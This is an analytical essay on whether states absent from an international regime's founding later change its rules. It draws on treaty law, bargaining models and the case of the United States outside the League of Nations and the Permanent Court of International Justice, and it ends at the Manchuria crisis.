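# Do powers that skip the founding of an international regime later reshape it?

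## What exactly is claimed about powers that miss a founding?

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and organizations by which states govern one matter, such as mining on the deep seabed, trade in goods or the prosecution of war crimes. Most regimes start with a treaty, and often a major state is not a member when it takes effect. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Britain joined the European Community fifteen years after its founding treaty took effect. A common view is that a state in this position is at a disadvantage, because other governments have written the rules and it must accept them as they are.

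People who hold this view may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that a power absent from the founding cannot redesign the regime later and can only join on the founders' terms or stay out. The weak claim is that it can redesign the regime, but with more difficulty and sacrifice than if it had been a founder.

The strong claim is the old French adage *les absents ont toujours tort* (the absent are always in the wrong). Smith (2017), in *Absent from the start*, drew this lesson from Britain's late entry into Europe. Britain declined to be a founder in 1957. By the time it joined in 1973, the six founding states had settled the budget, farm and fisheries policies that British politicians would later attack. On entry it had to accept all existing Community rules (Seidel 2019, *Britain, the Common Agricultural Policy and the Challenges of Membership*), which the LSE's Brexit blog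 (2018) put at 30,000 pages in 1970. This evidence shows that Britain had no influence on the policies at the outset, which is close to true by definition. It doesn't show whether Britain could change things after joining, and Smith mentions in passing that it did manage to stay out of the euro.

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, used the English equivalent at Davos in January 2026, in a speech that The Daily Star printed as *A world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile*. He said middle powers must act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on ...". He then said that great powers can go it alone for now. So he was using the adage to warn countries like Canada, and he left open whether the United States or China has anything to fear.

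Practitioners tend to describe something closer to the weak claim. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, testified to a Senate committee about the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which President Reagan had refused to sign. Bellinger (2012) said in *Testimony of John B. Bellinger III* that changes made in 1994 had met all of Reagan's concerns about seabed mining. He added that the International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, was adopting mining rules without American input, and that the United States could not stop it by staying away. Bellinger was arguing for joining, so he had reason to stress the drawbacks of absence. Opponents of joining reply, in UNCLOS Debate's *No tangible benefit for the U.S. In having a seat*, that the benefits of a seat are hard to prove or quantify.

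One clear case of an absent power later redesigning a regime would refute the strong claim, that such powers never do. No single case can settle the weak claim, that they get less than they would have as founders, because nobody observes what they would have obtained. Staying away may instead strengthen a power's bargaining position, if founders concede more to a power they still hope to recruit than to one that has already joined.

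### How a treaty regime comes into being

A treaty usually goes through negotiation, signature, ratification, entry into force, accession and amendment, and a state's legal standing differs at each step. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for how states make treaties.

Negotiation ends when the participants adopt a text. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A power can therefore take part in years of drafting and still lose the final vote.

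Signing most multilateral treaties does not oblige a state to carry them out. The state must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if it makes clear that it will not become a party, meaning a state legally bound by the treaty. To become a party, it must normally ratify the treaty by depositing a document with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) distinguishes this international act from domestic approval, which a country's constitution may require first. Ratification generally has no time limit, so a state can remain a signatory for decades.

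The treaty then enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The founders choose the threshold, and their choice matters a great deal for absent powers. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, required ratification by any sixty states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can hold up the treaty by not ratifying. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 falls between the two. For full entry into force, it required twelve producing countries with at least 60 per cent of the producers' votes and ten consuming countries with 60 per cent of world imports. This formula gives a large trader more weight than a small one. Some treaties also permit states to apply the rules provisionally before the treaty is formally in force for them.

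A state that arrives later joins by accession, which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, defines as accepting an offer to become a party to a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. The text is no longer up for discussion, but the state may attach a reservation, which excludes or modifies certain provisions for that state. The treaty must not forbid the reservation, and the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose. If the treaty founds an organization, the organization normally has to accept the reservation too, and the existing members often vote on whether to let the state in.

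Treaty law disadvantages outsiders most when a treaty is amended. The parties amend a treaty by agreement, and every state that has consented to the treaty may help negotiate a proposed amendment. A state that has not consented has no such right, and if it accedes later, it ordinarily joins the amended version. A treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, although a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary law. Any influence an outsider has over the rules must therefore come from something other than treaty law.

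This scheme has a gap before a treaty enters into force, when states cannot yet use its amendment procedure. States that want to revise the text then negotiate a supplementary agreement. According to the *Treaty Handbook*, it is not unusual for all interested states to take part in those talks, alongside the ones that have signed or ratified. The handbook's example is the 1994 agreement on seabed mining, which made the changes that Bellinger credited with answering Reagan. If a founding lasts from the first draft until the rules take effect, these changes were made before it ended, and a defender of the strong claim could fairly object that powers outside the treaty could still take part in the founding.

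### Four kinds of absence

A power may have had no part in drafting the rules, or it may have helped draft them and then not joined. It may also have joined and later left, as Japan left the League of Nations in the 1930s, or the members may have kept it out.

States that miss a founding are excluded more often than the word "skipping" suggests. The political scientist Christina Davis argues that founders often leave entry rules vague on purpose so that members can choose whom to admit. In *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), she analysed more than 200 multilateral economic organizations and found that a state's alliances and UN voting record help to predict membership, alongside trade ties. Cold War alliances helped Japan and South Korea get into the postwar trade regime, while the Soviet Union and China remained outside for over fifty years.

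A country can be absent first by choice and then by exclusion. Britain chose not to help found the European Community, and President de Gaulle of France then vetoed its applications in 1963 and 1967. Seidel traces the 1963 veto partly to Britain's wish to influence the farm policy while it was still being developed. Smith adds that in 1969 the six members agreed to complete and deepen their policies before admitting anyone, so that Britain could not weaken integration when it joined. The founders kept Britain out because they expected it to change the Community, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that latecomers cannot change a regime.

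In most of the well-known American cases, the United States helped to write the rules and then did not join. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center calls President Woodrow Wilson the primary architect of the League, but the Senate rejected the treaty that contained it. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to submit its own proposal for the law of the sea (Digeser, *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*). American delegates took part in the talks on the Rome Statute (covered in IEER's *Rule of Power or Rule of Law?*, 2003) and on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, notes that President Clinton signed Kyoto. The United States never ratified it.

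These cases test absence from membership, but they are poor evidence about absence from drafting, because the agreements the United States stayed out of already contained much of what it had asked for. Digeser takes the Clinton administration's decision to abide by the sea treaty as a sign that the negotiations had advanced American interests. A power in that position may change nothing later because it has little left to change. Britain at the start of the European Community is a closer test of absence from drafting, as is China, which had little part in setting up the bodies that manage the internet's names and addresses.

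### Six possible outcomes

An absent power reshapes a regime when it causes the regime's rules, their reach or their effect to change in the direction it wanted. An absence can be followed by six kinds of outcome, which have different implications for the strong claim.

| Outcome | What happens | Bearing on the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rules rewritten | The members change the general rules in the direction the absent power wanted | Refutes it |
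| Exemption granted | The rules stand, but a decision frees the power from part of them | Counts partly against it |
| Regime weakened | The rules stand on paper but cover or achieve less without the power | Leaves it intact, since damage is not redesign |
| Regime replaced or rivalled | The power builds or backs another institution for the same matter | Leaves it intact, though the founders' rules lose ground |
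| Power joins on the founders' terms | The power accedes and accepts the existing rules | Supports it |
| No effect | The regime carries on and the power stays out | Supports it, if the power wanted a change |

Weakening is hard to classify because a regime may suffer from a power's absence even though that power never wished it harm. In that case, the power has not reshaped the regime in the sense used here. The extent of the damage also depends on how the founders designed the treaty. In UNCLOS Debate's *Adversaries using U.S. absence from UNCLOS to modify martime law*, supporters of American accession to the sea treaty argue that it goes on governing the oceans without the United States, whereas Kyoto and the test-ban treaty are irrelevant or inoperable without it. "Irrelevant" is a partisan description of Kyoto, which took effect in 2005 without American ratification, but the test-ban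 treaty cannot enter into force until every listed state has ratified it.

A single case can also have several outcomes over time. The members of the Law of the Sea treaty rewrote its mining rules in 1994, and the United States had still not joined when Bellinger testified in 2012.

### Evidence that the absent power was the cause

An absent power may benefit from a change it did not bring about. Evidence of its influence should include at least a recorded demand that came before the change and was specific enough to compare with the result. The evidence is much better if the two match in details that no other state had reason to want. By Bellinger's account, the 1994 changes gave the United States a permanent seat on the council of the Seabed Authority. Reserving a seat for a state that has not yet joined is hard to explain except as an attempt to bring the United States in. Negotiating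 records in which members explain why they are giving way would be stronger still, although diplomats' later recollections may exaggerate their own side's part.

The next step is to rule out other explanations. The members may have wanted the change themselves, or prices, technology or the balance of power may have shifted. Other outsiders may also have pushed for the change. Bellinger points out that other industrialized countries, including Britain and Germany, had also refused to sign the sea treaty, so they may deserve some of the credit. A long delay makes it harder to tell what caused a change. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 1984, after an American official had predicted that the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform. Serious reform came only in 1999, under a new director-general, and many other things could have contributed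 to it in those fifteen years.

Comparing cases helps when records are sparse. If the same power made other demands that failed, the differences between those demands and the successful one may show what its pressure could and could not achieve. If a similar regime with no major power missing changed in the same way at about the same time, the power's absence probably had little to do with the change. The evidence relevant to the weak claim is what the power had to accept: the years of waiting, the concessions it made in exchange, and the rules that members adopted in the meantime.

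### A skewed set of cases

A great power's quarrel with a regime tends to enter the textbooks when something dramatic follows, such as a collapse or a climb-down, while quieter absences attract little study. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's account of State Department figures, 42 treaties that presidents had sent to the Senate were still awaiting its consent in late August 2018. Only a few of them, including the sea treaty, come up regularly in arguments about absent powers. If most of the others carried on much as before, the famous cases make absence seem to matter more often than it does.

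The cases also mostly concern the United States. According to *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, it remains outside multilateral treaties more often than not, including some that nearly every other state has joined. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that this reluctance continually weakens the country's credibility and influence. Part of the cause is domestic, since a president can sign a treaty but needs the Senate's consent to ratify it. The country has had a market and a military that few other absentees could match, so what it obtained from outside may be a poor guide to what Britain or Japan could have obtained.

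Powers that stay out of a regime, or that members keep out, often disagree with the founders. A simple comparison of absent and present powers therefore mixes the effects of absence and disagreement. Davis's data cover many countries, but they measure who becomes a member. Evidence about what happens to the rules afterwards has to come from the histories of particular regimes.

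## Why would founding rules last, and when could an outsider change them?

Political scientists disagree about how lasting a regime's founding rules are. Some emphasize lock-in, the tendency of these rules to persist because changing them takes considerable effort or because some state can veto the change. Others reply that rules persist only while dissatisfied states lack a better alternative. An outside power's chances of changing the rules depend a good deal on which account fits the regime.

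### Why founders' rules persist

Amending the founding treaty of an international organization usually requires unanimity or a supermajority. A few members who like the current rules can therefore block changes, and a power that hasn't joined has to win those members over without a vote of its own to trade.

Rules become even harder to change once governments and companies have adapted to them. After some years, governments have passed laws to match the regime and trained officials in its procedures, and companies have invested on the assumption that the rules will stay. They cannot recover what they spent, and adapting to new rules would mean spending more. Officials also tend to prefer an institution whose faults they know to an untried one.

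Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), describes a "World War II effect" in today's institutions. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the five main Allied powers. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while China and Russia, both permanent members, together paid less than 5 per cent. Voting shares in the International Monetary Fund have tended to favour founding members over later ones. Senior posts follow a similar pattern. In 2012 international organizations had 337 high-ranking French officers and 49 Japanese ones, although Lipscy attributes part of the East Asian shortfall to language barriers and limited labour mobility. Japan and Germany had belonged to these bodies for decades, so membership alone had not given them a founder's influence.

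A powerful founder may want this rigidity. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) studies the settlements that followed major wars, when the leading victor could dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions. Institutions limit how the victor can use its power, but in exchange it gets favourable rules that may outlast its superiority. The weaker states get some assurance that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry acknowledges that they also have a reason to refuse, since they could wait for a better deal if they expect the leading state to decline. He thinks the exchange works best when the gap in power is wide and the states are democracies.

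This argument concerns orders built by the strongest state. Founders who start without that state cannot offer its restraint, so the argument gives less reason to expect their rules to last. The argument is also disputed for institutions that the United States did found. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubted its central idea that institutions such as NATO bind states. Ikenberry re-examined his case in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), while the first Trump administration was attacking the postwar order. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, finds that major powers are defecting from institutions that nonetheless show "persistent resilience".

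Founders also write protections for weaker members into their treaties. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) examined the founding treaties of organizations that states created between 1945 and 2005. The more unequal the founders were, the more often the treaty gave members a veto or a right to leave. The paper suggests this is because powerful states need weaker ones to take part, and the weaker ones can refuse until they have some defence against later decisions. The researchers' 2025 summary, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, reports exit clauses in 41 per cent of organizations that decide unanimously, 57 per cent of those where each state has one vote and the majority decides, and 77 per cent of those where votes are weighted. Vetoes and exit rights therefore look like substitutes, although a correlation cannot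 show what the negotiators had in mind. There is more direct evidence for the IMF. While states were creating the Fund, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that small nations' freedom to withdraw would discourage larger ones from using their votes without restraint.

An earlier working paper by Daßler and colleagues models this reasoning formally. In the model, the majority can adopt policies that move value from weak members to itself. If membership is worth 20 to a weak state that can leave freely, the majority can take at most 20 before that state leaves.

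A veto that persuaded a small state to help found the regime can later stop the members from changing the rules for a large state that stayed out. But a state that joins later can also demand changes by threatening not to join, as the small state could at the founding. When the European Union was preparing to expand eastwards, the states about to join demanded and won a right to leave, according to Daßler and colleagues.

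### How founders can make staying out worse

Founders can sometimes bring in a reluctant state without changing anything for it. *Ruling the World* (Gruber, 2000) explains this by "go-it-alone power". Some states can gain from cooperating with one another even if others stay out, and the regime they found may worsen the position of the states outside it. A free-trade area, for instance, may draw investment away from a neighbour that does not belong. The neighbour might prefer that the area had never been founded, but it must now choose between membership and exclusion. It may therefore join even though membership leaves it worse off than it was before the founding. It then stays because leaving would mean exclusion, not a return to the situation before the founding.

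Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, applies this reasoning to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). He argues that the governments of Mexico and Canada "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement, and that they joined without being bullied because they did not want their neighbours to go ahead without them. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, argues similarly that the architects of Europe's monetary regime could take away others' option of keeping the status quo. Britain's late entry into the European Community also seems to fit this argument.

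Go-it-alone power works only if the founders can do without the outsider and their regime leaves it worse off. A large economy with many other partners may lose little. Some regimes even benefit the states outside them. If the members reduce pollution that crosses borders, a state that stays out gets cleaner air without contributing. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credited Gruber with new insights into why states join such institutions, but disagreed with his explanation for their growing number and strength.

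### Outside options and rival institutions

A state's outside option is what it gets if it stays out of the regime. Lipscy argues that members adjust an institution's rules faster when dissatisfied states have good alternatives, much as competition forces firms to adapt. Many kinds of donors can give development aid, so a country unhappy with the World Bank can spend its money elsewhere. Managing a financial crisis requires overseeing many countries and providing large sums at short notice, which favours a single institution with worldwide membership. A country unhappy with the IMF therefore has fewer alternatives.

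In the early 1980s Japan demanded more influence in both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and threatened to withhold money if refused. It achieved its aims much faster in the World Bank. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, Lipscy uses the similarities between the two institutions to separate the effect of competition from other causes. However, Japan already belonged to both, so it could threaten to reduce its contributions, while a power outside an institution can only offer to start contributing.

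Erik Voeten similarly argued in 2001 that the United States can win concessions from other veto-holding states on the UN Security Council because it can act without the council's approval. In *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024) found in twelve case studies that the power to block an institution's decisions affects whether a dissatisfied state contests it from inside or outside. A power that never joined has no blocking vote, so it has to rely mostly on outside pressure.

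An outsider can increase the pressure for new rules by building or backing another institution that covers the same issue. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this competitive regime creation. Members of the older regime may then change their rules to keep states from moving to the rival. Kruck and Zangl, in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (2020), describe how the United States negotiated on trade in services with a group of willing countries outside the World Trade Organization (WTO). The prospect of a separate regime strengthened the US demand for new rules inside the WTO.

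A rival regime is practical when a smaller group can achieve something useful by itself. States that wanted stricter rules on anti-personnel mines bypassed a deadlocked older convention and wrote the Ottawa Convention, which was worth having even without every military power. A rival is less practical when the regime is a cartel to support the price of sugar, because a second cartel would undercut the first.

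Members can also press one another for change by threatening to cooperate separately. In *Club-in-the-club*, Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues model an organization in which every member can veto reform. If the more committed members threaten to form an inner club, the others may contribute more in order to prevent it, so a unanimity rule need not lead to stagnation. Vetoes therefore protect founding rules less well when the members who want change can form their own group.

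### Replacing an institution instead of reforming it

States sometimes end an organization and transfer its work to a new one, as when the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Scholars call this institutional succession, and some sixty organizations founded since 1900 took over a predecessor's members and main functions this way. A group of states negotiates a new treaty outside the old organization, and every other state decides for itself whether to sign. Once enough states have moved, those that refused cannot keep the old rules by voting against the new ones, and must either join the successor or do without it.

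The International Sugar Council, which began in 1937, shows how a change of procedure can defeat a veto. Its members needed a 75 per cent majority to amend the treaty, and the United States and Britain had long controlled the agenda. In 1968 sugar exporters, including Cuba, completed a treaty for a successor organization. The new treaty would take effect once states with 60 per cent of the exporters' votes and 50 per cent of the importers' votes had ratified it. Britain joined with a smaller share of the votes than before, and the United States stayed out.

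The WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995 by a similar method. Many developing countries did not intend to sign new agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada put all the agreements into one package and withdrew from GATT, so a country that refused the package would lose its guaranteed access to their markets. Of the 128 parties to GATT, 76 became WTO members at once, and 36 more countries joined within a year.

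Members led both replacements. A power outside a treaty cannot end it, so to replace the treaty it would need enough members to leave. A replacement also may not satisfy every state that wanted change. In 2001 France and other European producers arranged a successor to the international wine office, partly because of a dispute with newer producers over winemaking rules. Their concessions were enough for Australia and Chile but not for the United States, which had belonged to the old office and declined to join the new organization. In 2006 the United States made an agreement with the European Community. Each side accepted the other's winemaking practices, and the United States agreed to respect certain names of origin, such as Champagne. The United States thus secured access to the European market without joining the organization or changing its rules.

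### Threats, offers and arguments

Kruck and Zangl distinguish four ways a state can get an institution's members to change the rules. In power bargaining, it threatens to undermine the institution, for example by withdrawing support or creating a competitor. In strategic co-optation, it offers money or other help in exchange for a better position. The other two strategies rely on argument. In principled persuasion, the state tries to convince members that a change would make the institution fairer or more effective. In rhetorical coercion, it shames them before an audience by pointing out that they do not live up to their own principles.

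Outsiders have used most of these methods. China became an observer at the Arctic Council mainly by promising practical and material support. It also argued that it was the Arctic's nearest neighbour outside the council. It never openly threatened to set up a rival, but its ability to do so probably helped. In the late nineteenth century, Japan combined persuasion with accusations of hypocrisy to end the "unequal treaties" that Western powers had imposed on it.

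In the cases Kruck and Zangl review, power bargaining was generally no more successful than the other methods. For instance, Japan tried it on the International Whaling Commission, and the commission kept its ban on commercial whaling. There are too few cases for a reliable success rate, and states choose the method they expect to work, so threats may have been more common in harder disputes.

Another finding is that an outsider's chance of changing the rules depends on how closely its interests match the members'. If their interests are far apart, no change may be acceptable to both sides. If they are very close, the members can expect the outsider to cooperate even without a change. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan faced this second problem when they sought permanent seats on the Security Council in the early 2000s, because the existing members could assume that all four would keep supporting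 UN peace missions without the seats.

### A bargain in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a regime's members get 60 units of value without an absent power and would get 100 if it joined under the original rules. The power gets 30 outside and would get 20 inside under those rules, so it stays out. The members can offer a concession, which is a rule change that moves value from them to the power. For simplicity, each unit they give up is worth one unit to the power.

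The power will join only for a concession of at least 10, which raises its payoff inside from 20 to the 30 it gets outside. The members will concede up to 40, because beyond that they would have less than the 60 they get without the power. Bargaining decides where the concession falls between 10 and 40. The power's entry raises the combined payoff from 90 to 120. If the two sides split this gain of 30 equally, each gets 15 more than it would without a deal. The members end with 75 and the power with 45, which requires a concession of 25.

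Suppose next that the founding cuts the power's outside payoff from 30 to 10, as go-it-alone power would. The original rules give it 20 inside, so it joins under those rules if the members refuse to negotiate. It gets 10 less than before the founding, but it would lose another 10 by staying out. This outcome depends on whether the power believes the members' refusal. Its entry now produces a gain of 50, and splitting that gain equally would still give the power a concession of 15. Strict amendment rules can help the founders by making a refusal easier to believe.

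Either of two other changes would prevent a deal. If the members get 95 without the power, they will give up at most 5 for its entry, and it still needs 10. If they get 60 without it but reopening the rules lowers their payoff by 35, they again can offer only 5. With the original payoffs, a deal is possible as long as reopening the rules lowers the members' payoff by no more than 30.

| Situation | Least the power will accept | Most the members will pay | Result |
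|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 40 | Deal; an equal split gives 25 |
| Power gets only 10 outside | 0 | 40 | Power joins unchanged if the members hold firm |
| Members get 95 without the power | 10 | 5 | No deal |
| Reopening costs the members 35 | 10 | 5 | No deal |
| Reopening costs the members 20 | 10 | 20 | Deal; an equal split gives 15 |
| Power gets 65 outside | 45 | 40 | No deal |

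The weak claim holds in the row with a reopening cost of 20, because the power gets 15 but could have had 25 if the members had settled the matter before the cost arose.

Let *n* be what the members gain from the power's entry under the original rules, *s* the amount by which the power prefers to stay out under those rules, and *c* what the members lose by reopening them. In general, the members have to change the rules to bring the power in, and can do so without losing overall, when *s* is greater than zero and no greater than *n* − *c*. In the original example, *n* is 40, *s* is 10 and *c* is zero.

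In a historical case, this means checking whether the members needed the power, whether its outside option was good enough that it would not join under the existing rules, and whether reopening those rules was not too burdensome. The outside option can also be too good. A power that gets 65 outside needs a concession of 45, which is more than its entry is worth to the members.

What members and the outside power would gain or lose by changing the rules has to be inferred from indirect evidence. One sign is whether members complain that they lack money, markets or enforcement without the power. Another is whether the power has a working alternative or only talks about one. How hard it is to reopen the rules depends on the amendment procedure and on how much members have already built around the existing rules. Reopening is usually easier before a treaty takes effect, and states agreed the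 1994 changes to the seabed mining rules while the treaty was not yet in force.

### What the numbers leave out

The example treats the power as a single actor that joins whenever it would benefit. But an American president may negotiate a concession and then fail to get the Senate's consent. Members who foresee this may refuse the concession, or they may change the rules and still not get the new member.

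Founders may also plan for changes of government. Gruber argues in *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance* (1999) that this helps explain NAFTA's institutions. Joint bodies for settling disputes can make cooperation less burdensome for a later government that dislikes the agreement, giving that government less reason to undermine it. Gruber later asked whether the same worry about political turnover lay behind the flexibility of newer arrangements, including Europe's monetary union. Flexible rules should make later concessions easier, so a founder's precautions against its own successors could also help an outsider.

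A concession to a newcomer may also hurt one member much more than the others, and if that member has a veto, it can block a deal that would benefit the group. *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (2011) argues that members who expect to lose from an enlargement can threaten to block the accession talks to obtain more for themselves. The others may then have to compensate the objector, which leaves less to offer the newcomer.

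Beliefs about legitimacy can lead members to reject a deal that would benefit them because they see it as a reward for defiance, or to accept one that leaves them worse off because refusing would embarrass them. Kruck and Zangl discuss a survey of elites in six countries about eight international institutions. Respondents' views of an institution's legitimacy depended little on how well their own country was represented, and arguments from principles such as democracy seemed more promising. A power that complains only about its own lack of a seat may therefore persuade few people.

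A rising power may also gain by waiting if its alternatives to the regime improve each year, while the members would do better to settle early. The members' needs can change suddenly. For years, European members of the IMF blocked larger voting shares for China and other emerging economies. They gave way in 2010, when the eurozone crisis had forced several European countries to borrow from the Fund and the Fund needed more money from the emerging economies.

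## What happened when the United States stayed out of the League of Nations?

The League of Nations lasted from 10 January 1920 until 1946, and the United States never joined. Its history shows whether the members changed their rules to bring the country in, and what the United States could achieve from outside.

### The Covenant and the Senate

The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty with Germany. It set up an Assembly, in which each member had one vote, and a smaller Council. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan were entitled to permanent Council seats, and the Assembly chose four other members. Most decisions in either body needed the agreement of every member present, though a majority could settle procedural questions.

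Under Article 10, members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against external attack, and the Council would "advise upon the means" of doing so. Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of its promise to try peaceful settlement first, all the other members had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The Council could recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, but could not order any member to send them.

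A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, thought Article 10 would oblige every member to aid any member under attack. Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, proposed ratifying the treaty with fourteen reservations. Under the most important one, the United States would have no duty to defend another country, or to use its forces under any part of the treaty, unless Congress agreed in the particular case.

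Other reservations concerned American independence more broadly. The United States alone would decide which questions were domestic, including immigration and tariffs. It alone would interpret the Monroe Doctrine, its policy against European interference in the Americas, although President Wilson had already obtained a clause protecting the doctrine. It would also ignore League decisions in which an empire and its dominions had cast more than one vote, as the British Empire could. At least three of the four other main victors had to accept the reservations in writing.

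Some senators opposed the League on any terms. William Borah argued that once an American delegate had voted for a war in the Council, Congress would not dare refuse to send troops. When colleagues argued that the unanimity rule gave enough protection, he replied that Prussia, Austria and Russia had divided Poland by unanimous consent. Wilson called Lodge's version a "nullification of the treaty" and urged Democrats to reject it. On 19 November 1919 the Senate defeated the treaty with the reservations by 55 votes to 39, and without them by 53 to 38. In March 1920 the treaty with revised reservations received 49 votes to 35 (Annenberg Classroom, *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*), seven short of the required two-thirds.

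A majority of senators was ready to join with American reservations, and the founders might have accepted these. Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary who had just been on a mission to Washington, published a letter advising the Allies to accept them. The Spectator's *An American Transformation* agreed with him, but noted that he gave only a personal opinion. According to a February 1920 press report in the National Library of New Zealand, several senators said Grey had shown them a cable in which the British prime minister, Lloyd George, called the reservations satisfactory. This is second-hand evidence from politicians with an interest in the matter, and Japan would probably have refused the reservation about its rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. Still, nothing suggests that the founders kept the United States out by refusing to bargain.

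### Did members change the Covenant to win the United States over?

An amendment to the Covenant took effect only when every Council member and a majority of the Assembly's members had ratified it. The notes to the State Department Office of the Historian's edition of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* list the amendments that took effect in 1924 and 1926. They concerned the sharing of expenses, the use of courts to settle disputes and the election of Council members. None dealt with Lodge's main objections.

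Canada came closest to obtaining what Lodge had wanted. After failing to have Article 10 deleted, it proposed in 1922 that no member should have to engage in an act of war without its own parliament's consent, which was very like Lodge's reservation. But none of the twenty government replies printed in the League of Nations' *Amendment to Article 10 of the Covenant Proposed by the Canadian Delegation* (1923) gives American membership as a reason for the change. Hungary supported it because of its own constitution. France thought the point too obvious to need an amendment, and Poland thought the change would make Article 10's guarantee worthless.

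Canada then settled for a resolution that interpreted the article in the same way. According to the New Zealand delegate's report, also in the National Library of New Zealand, all the principal powers in the League voted for the resolution in 1923, many states abstained, and only Persia voted against it, which defeated it under the unanimity rule. The great powers had accepted something like Lodge's reading of Article 10, apparently for their own reasons, but the text did not change.

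The United States also got some benefits of membership without joining. The League supervised the mandates, which were former German and Ottoman territories that Britain, France, Japan and other members administered. In February 1921 the United States protested that it had not agreed to the terms, and the Council postponed its approval of several mandates. American diplomats then negotiated separate treaties with the governments in charge. According to the Office of the Historian, these treaties gave the United States rights equivalent to those of League members in several of the territories, along with copies of the annual reports that the League received. The United States took on none of the duties in Articles 10 and 16.

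### A court rewritten for a state that did not join

Members tried hardest to accommodate the United States over the Permanent Court of International Justice, which opened in 1922. The Court had its own treaty, so a state could join it without joining the League. It judged disputes that states brought to it and gave advisory opinions on legal questions from the League's Council or Assembly. American opponents of joining feared that an advisory opinion might decide a matter affecting the United States without its consent.

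In January 1926 the Senate agreed to join the Permanent Court of International Justice by 76 votes to 17, according to *Time*, but it attached five conditions. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Resolution No. 5* (1926) required that the United States have an equal vote in electing judges, freedom to withdraw at any time and a veto over changes to the Court's Statute. Joining would create no legal tie to the League, and Congress would decide the country's fair share of the expenses. The Court had to make its advisory opinions public, and it could not consider a request for one on any question in which the United States "has or claims an interest" without U.S. consent.

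The Court's member states objected mainly to this last veto. They met in September 1926 and offered a narrower version. The Spectator argued that the full demand would reward non-membership, since the United States could hold up any business in which it chose to claim an interest. President Coolidge would not ask the Senate to soften its terms, and the matter went no further for more than two years.

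Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a compromise in 1929. *The New Protocol for American Accession to the Permanent Court* (Jessup, 1930) describes how it worked. The League would tell the United States about any proposal to ask the Court for an opinion, and the two sides would discuss whether it affected American interests. If a request reached the Court before these talks had taken place, the Court would suspend its proceedings. *Accession of the United States of America to the Protocol of Signature* (UK Foreign Office, 1930) prints the central provision, which gave an American objection the same force as a League member's vote against the request. If the two sides still disagreed, the United States could withdraw without anyone treating its departure as unfriendly.

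League members had never settled whether one negative vote could block a request for an opinion, so the provision left the extent of the American veto uncertain. Secretary of State Stimson nevertheless concluded that the provision met the Senate's objections. Fifty states had signed the protocol by the time Jessup wrote. President Roosevelt asked the Senate to approve it in January 1935, but the vote was 52 to 36, again seven short of two-thirds. The protocol needed American ratification, so it never took effect.

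One part of the American programme did take effect. The Court revised its rules on public notice and hearings in July 1926, six months after the Senate's resolution, and members then wrote those rules into an amended Statute that took effect in 1936. The timing suggests American influence, although the Court's earlier practice had already moved partly in this direction. On the larger demands, members offered the United States nearly everything it asked for, but it still did not join. The strong claim is therefore too pessimistic about what founders will offer, but these larger concessions did not reshape the regime because they never took effect.

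### Manchuria, Italy and the labour organization

In September 1931 Japanese forces began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The following month the Council invited the United States to join its discussions, and only Japan voted against. Prentiss Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, sat at the Council table, but his instructions allowed him to discuss only the Kellogg–Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty, signed by the United States, that renounced war. When the Council met in Paris in November, the American envoy stayed away from the table.

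Stimson had more influence by declaring a policy of his own. In January 1932 he announced that the United States would not recognize changes made in breach of the pact, and the Assembly adopted a similar rule in March. Members probably took up an outsider's policy so quickly because it required little of them. Non-recognition did not remove Japan from Manchuria. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan, which then gave notice that it would leave the League.

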